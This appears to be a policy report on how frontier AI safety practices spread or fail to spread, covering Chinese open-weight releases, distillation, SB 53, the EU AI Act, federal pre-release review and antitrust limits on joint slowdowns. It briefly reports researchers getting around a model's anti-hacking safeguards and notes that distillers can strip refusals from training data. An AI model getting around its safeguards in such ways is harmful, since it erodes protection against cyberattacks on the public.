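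American developers had already restricted their strongest hacking models earlier in 2026, so Z.ai may have copied them. It also had its own reason to delay releasing the weights, because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected. If open models trail closed ones by four months, the two-week delay gave defenders only about an eighth more time to prepare. Z.ai has since published the weights, and the download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists the model's scores on hacking tests but describes no safeguards.

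Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had helped British and American government testers with cyberattacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. For the new model, Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

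Moonshot therefore gave up about a tenth of the model's measured hacking ability, using a safeguard that remains after it publishes the weights. This is a substantive but modest adoption of a safety practice, since K3.1 Pro is still better at hacking than the model before it. The company said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the limit will rise whenever an American developer releases a model that is better at hacking.

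Moonshot also had other reasons to act. China had proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware a week earlier, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, and American officials had been threatening Chinese developers with sanctions since July. This makes it hard to tell how much the leaders' example influenced Moonshot. The clearest sign of imitation is the name of ByteDance's new safety team, "Alignment & Preparedness", which resembles that of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

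### Capability without the safeguards

A developer can also distil a leader's model, which means training its own model on the leader's answers, without adopting any of the leader's safety rules. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's skill, but not the filters, monitoring and user bans, which are separate systems. It may not learn to refuse dangerous requests either, because the developer can remove every refusal from the answers before training.

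Distillation makes free-riding easier because it lowers the cost of developing a capable model but not the cost of making it safe. It also undermines the bargain that Stafford and Trager proposed, because a rival that can extract a leader's knowledge has less reason to promise restraint in exchange for it.

How much Chinese developers rely on distillation is disputed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that its developer, Z.ai, did not respond to a request for comment. Lawfare reported that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building a platform for large-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had found watermarks from American models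 in Chinese ones. Such watermarks would show some copying, but not how much of a model's ability came from it.

The leaders' safeguards may limit what others can copy. On a test of whether models can write working attacks on the Chrome browser, leading American models averaged 76.2%, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. The public versions of American models may refuse so many of these requests that rivals can collect few good answers. But this protection ends if a rival can develop the skill itself. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on its own hacking exercises, and the model scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

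### The charge that standards shut rivals out

Some critics think the leaders' standards are meant to burden smaller rivals. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises everyone's costs, including its own, if it raises the market price enough. This can be cheaper than selling at a loss to drive rivals out, because the firm may gain immediately and does not need its rivals to close.

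Suppose a safety rule costs every company 50 and, by making it harder to compete, raises the price of AI services by 1. A leader that sells 100 units collects another 100 and pays 50, so it gains 50. A small company that sells 10 units collects another 10 and pays 50, so it loses 40. Ignoring any change in sales, a company that sells *q* units gains from the rule when

*q* × Δ*p* > *F*,

where Δ*p* is the rise in price and *F* is the fixed cost of complying. Here, any company that sells more than 50 units gains.

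Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that he fears governments will let AI companies "form a safety cartel" (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). He believes that many people at these companies sincerely worry about safety. But because the companies have little protection from cheaper competitors, he thinks they should not decide what counts as an acceptable risk. He does not object to safety rules as such, and considers the European Union's AI Act a better approach.

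Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices. She attributes the calls to both safety concerns and commercial anxiety.

Before the first AI safety summit in 2023, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepted that researchers should study existential threats but argued that talk of them could distract politicians from more immediate harms, such as misinformation. On this view, a standard designed around catastrophes could make a company like Cohere spend money on the leaders' concerns instead of its customers' problems.

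Publishing an open standard raises a rival's costs only if someone makes the standard hard to refuse, such as a government that writes it into law or large customers that insist on it. Otherwise the rival can ignore it. The cost argument is therefore stronger against lobbying for compulsory rules, and against private testing schemes like the one in Washington, than against a policy or tool on a website.

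### Exemptions, free tools and neutral owners

Lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the European Union reserves its strictest duties for models that pose systemic risks. In the example above, an exempt company would collect the extra 10 and pay nothing. But a small developer can release a dangerous model. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would cover that developer, but would bring back the fixed costs the exemption was meant to remove.

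Free tools are harder to reconcile with a plan to exclude rivals. A leader that wanted compliance to be expensive would keep its tests and filters to itself. Anthropic and OpenAI instead gave away Petri and gpt-oss-safeguard, which spare small companies work that they are the least able to pay for. However, a leader could give away the cheap parts of a standard while lobbying to make the expensive parts compulsory.

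A neutral body can also take over a standard from its author, as the Agentic AI Foundation did with the Model Context Protocol. That foundation's parent, the Linux Foundation, maintains a licence that Nvidia uses for an open-weight model. These arrangements cover formats and licences, but each leading developer still writes and revises its own safety framework. METR's template is the closest to a neutrally owned safety framework, but no company has to use it.

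### How to tell the two motives apart

The companies' positions so far do not divide neatly into two camps. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict downloadable models prematurely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) notes that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, so they had commercial interests too. The letter also defended distillation as a technique, and one signatory, Mistral, might benefit from it.

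OpenAI later signed, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, although it had joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI's public support for open models is evidence against the idea that the leaders were running a cartel against them.

The Next Web notes that Anthropic's main stated worry about open weights has shifted from intellectual property theft to safety. Anthropic may have found a more persuasive argument for the same commercial goal, or the models may have become more dangerous. AISI, which sells no models, also warns that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting risk of misuse, so the concern could be sound even if it suits Anthropic's business.

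Choices in which safety and commercial advantage conflict would be better evidence of a leader's motives. A leader that mainly wants safety should support a cheaper test that works equally well, accept rules that cost it more than its rivals, and help small companies comply. A leader that mainly wants to exclude rivals should oppose exemptions for harmless small models and prefer rules that only a large company can afford. Its private lobbying would be more informative than its essays, because companies have less reason to make themselves look good in private.

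Researchers could also examine what happens after a standard becomes compulsory. If small developers leave the market and prices rise while dangerous releases continue, the standard has protected the leaders, whether or not they intended it. The claim that the standard shuts out competitors would look much weaker if small developers survived and dangerous releases became rarer.

Moonshot's method offers a more immediate test of a leader's motives. Suppose independent testers found that removing hacking material from the training data made open-weight models safe enough, even after others had trained them further. A leader worried about cyberattacks should then welcome such releases and share what it knows about filtering data. If it still cited cyberattacks when asking the government to ban those models, its motive would more likely be commercial advantage.

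## Do laws and joint standards bodies spread what a leader's example does not?

A statute modelled on a developer's safety policy binds rivals that could otherwise ignore the policy. In 2025 the European Union, California and New York each turned parts of the leading companies' frameworks into legal duties, and Williams and Freund call those frameworks a foundation for all three sets of rules. Unlike a leader's example, a law that binds every competitor also removes the disadvantage a careful company faces when its rivals skip a safeguard.

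### How a promise becomes a duty

The easiest way to turn a voluntary framework into law is to require every large developer to have one and penalize those that violate their own framework. California's SB 53 does this. Each company still writes its own thresholds and safeguards, but the state can fine it for failing to follow them.

European law works less directly. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most powerful models, but gives little detail on how. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, supplies that detail, with thresholds and safeguards much like those in company frameworks. Signing is voluntary, and Chatham House calls the code highly contested and vulnerable to political pressure. But a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act another way.

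| | EU AI Act and its code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from company frameworks | Risk thresholds with safeguards tied to them | A public framework covering thresholds, safeguards and security | A public framework similar to California's |
| Companies bound | Those offering the most powerful models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters | Developers with over $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as in California |
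| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What brings a penalty | Breaking the Act, whether or not the company signed the code | Failing to publish, report incidents or follow one's own framework, and making false statements | Failing to make required reports, and making false statements |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

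For a large company, the EU's maximum fine is much larger than California's. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue could save $20 million a year by skipping its tests. California would have to impose its maximum fine for 20 violations a year to cancel the saving. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so a just over 3% chance of paying it would be enough. California's law probably works more through publicity and the threat of a court case than through fines.

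### What the laws changed

In some respects California went further than the leaders. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, far below the thresholds for catastrophe Anthropic and OpenAI had set. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that only their staff use. A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, a requirement that addresses the unannounced revisions Zhu found.

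However, the law lets each developer decide when a model is too dangerous to release. A company could set its thresholds very high, publish them and still comply in full. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law enacted a year later was much closer to what the leading companies already did.

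The threat of fines may also have made companies more careful about where they put their promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now meets its statutory duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI also keeps its legal duties in a separate document. Companies understandably do not want an ambitious goal to become grounds for a fine. But this separation probably allows a developer to weaken its more ambitious policy without breaking the law, as long as it follows the legal one.

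The laws did even less to get companies without a published framework to publish one. Some developers updated their frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but the number of developers with one stayed at twelve. Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published one six months after SB 53 took effect. One reason is that the law's thresholds for revenue and computing power mainly cover large American companies, most of which already had frameworks. New York's law had not taken effect by December 2026, so it cannot have changed much either.

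A count of public frameworks could miss some of the effect. Mistral, for example, signed the EU code, under which a company with a sufficiently powerful model must give its framework to the EU's AI Office but often need not publish it. Mistral may therefore have written a framework that regulators could check but outsiders cannot see, so other developers could not learn from it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier differently, as models no more than a year behind the best. That would include the leading Chinese open-weight models, whatever their makers' revenue, since the estimates given earlier put them four to nine months behind. The paper also argues that publication alone cannot justify trust, because many important details are confidential and hard to interpret. It calls for independent auditors to examine whole companies, and for a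 separate body to hold the auditors to account. That oversight matters because the company usually pays the auditor, as with ISO 14001.

### The California and Brussels effects

A law can also influence companies and governments outside its territory. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers did not want to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met the limits. Other states then adopted the same limits, and manufacturers that had already paid to comply had less reason to object.

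The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because that is easier than running separate operations. The effect requires a large market, regulators able to enforce strict rules, and customers who cannot easily move elsewhere. It also depends on the cost of treating one market differently. Suppose a company earns 50 in Europe and complying there costs 10. Following the same rules elsewhere would cost another 15, while keeping a separate European version would cost 25, so the company will apply the European rules everywhere. If a separate version costs only 5, the company will apply them only in Europe.

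By this reasoning, rules on how a developer trains and tests a model should spread easily to other regions, because training a second model for one region would be very expensive. Rules on who may use a finished product should spread less, since a company can often switch a feature off in one country.

Even access to a model can be hard to limit by nationality. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

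Chatham House concludes that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Europe has few frontier developers and little chip manufacturing, so critics say it regulates an industry in which it has little at stake. Many governments that might have copied its rules have instead avoided firm regulation or sought deals with the United States and China.

That finding mostly concerns governments. Companies have responded more. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU code, though many already had similar policies. It is hard to tell whether American states learned from the EU. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers write and publish safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state rules. But California and the EU could have reached that position separately by copying the same companies.

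California's approach has spread more clearly within the United States, where New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass all three laws and argued for a federal version. This looks like Vogel's mechanism, since a company that already publishes a framework loses little when its rivals have to do the same. Supporting such laws also lets a leader influence developers that would not have followed its example alone.

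Amodei now thinks transparency is not enough. He wants outside experts to test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a release, as it can ground an unsafe aircraft, whereas SB 53 leaves the final decision to the developer.

### Washington's unpublished rules

The federal government already exercises some of this power without a statute. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to create a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that one clause disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

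Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company in an open letter. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, once Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

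Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the resulting arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the review as voluntary in name only. The description seems fair, since a company that has watched a rival lose its main product overnight will hesitate to refuse a review. But fear of a shutdown is a poor way to spread a standard, because the government negotiated Anthropic's terms privately and, as the Atlantic Council notes, they leave no clear guidance for the next company. Other developers know they should keep officials satisfied, but they don't know which safeguards would be enough.

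Congress could set public rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What a developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Meet no binding federal safety standard |
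| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Meet government safety standards, and accept liability when its models take unintended actions that affect third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest beyond what any leader does voluntarily. It would let the government's testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models may improve, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and frontier developers release several models a year.

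The three proposals also leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act developed from a draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, that would have overridden state laws on how companies build models, for a period of three years (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft the best federal safety framework so far but harmful overall, because it would have overridden so much state law. If a federal law sets only a minimum, California can still pass a stricter law and other states can still copy it.

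The White House is trying to increase the pressure on developers to follow its voluntary accord. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### What the leaders do together

Companies can also set up a joint body without waiting for legislators. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and its members have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how the sharing works are public.

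Only members can use the information the forum keeps secret. They may be more candid about a weakness in their models if only five other companies will hear of it, and attackers will learn less. But xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are outside the forum, so its private exchanges reach fewer companies than a published tool would. Members also sometimes cooperate directly, as when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot.

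In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on common standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The talks had begun in July, when Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the work would go ahead "with or without government support" but would not replace federal law (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*).

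Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. It can fine and expel its members, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. An AI version without legal backing would lack this power, and a developer that disliked its rules could leave. It might then resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which had wide membership but no real sanctions.

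Some developers may not join a joint standards body. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A joint standard would still help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google trust one another, but they already have the best safety ratings of any developers.

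### Why antitrust law may deter agreements

America's main competition law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies agreed to improve their models more slowly, a court could treat this like an agreement between manufacturers to cut production. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns of this risk and finds that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover it.

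Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits and harms to competition, but they do not count public safety as a separate benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule against competitive bidding among engineers, even though the engineers had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous construction.

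A company may stay out of a joint project that is almost certainly legal, because someone who wins a private antitrust case can recover three times the loss suffered. Suppose a project is worth $10 million to a company, and its lawyers see a 2% chance that a court will find the project illegal and put customers' losses at $300 million. If that happened, the company would owe $900 million. A 2% chance of owing that much is an expected cost of $18 million, which is more than the project is worth, so the company would decline.

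Companies also find it hard to settle antitrust doubts in advance. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and Just Security notes that a ruling on a particular plan often takes months. Lawfare suggests that the agencies could issue new guidance, or that Congress could create an antitrust exemption like the one that already covers sharing cybersecurity information.

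The legal risk is lowest for the kinds of cooperation that companies already find easiest. In 2014 the agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing weaknesses in AI models, but a poor fit for talks about release dates or the pace of development. Antitrust law is therefore most likely to deter agreements on restraint that hurts companies commercially, the kind they are least likely to practise alone. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent even the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

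PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver that would let developers coordinate on safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the AI companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a waiver limited to safety would still be broad if it let competitors decide together how fast to improve their products.

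Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, at least for a time (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Officials from both parties have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading developers from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it.

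Kanter is probably right about sharing information on threats and test methods, but his argument does not settle whether companies may agree to slow down. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. That would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but private plaintiffs could still sue, as Mondaq notes. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

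A law that limited the pace of development would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be slowing down to obey the law, not by agreement with one another. The SAFE AI Act could set such a limit for developers under American jurisdiction, but it would do little to slow a foreign developer that publishes its model weights.
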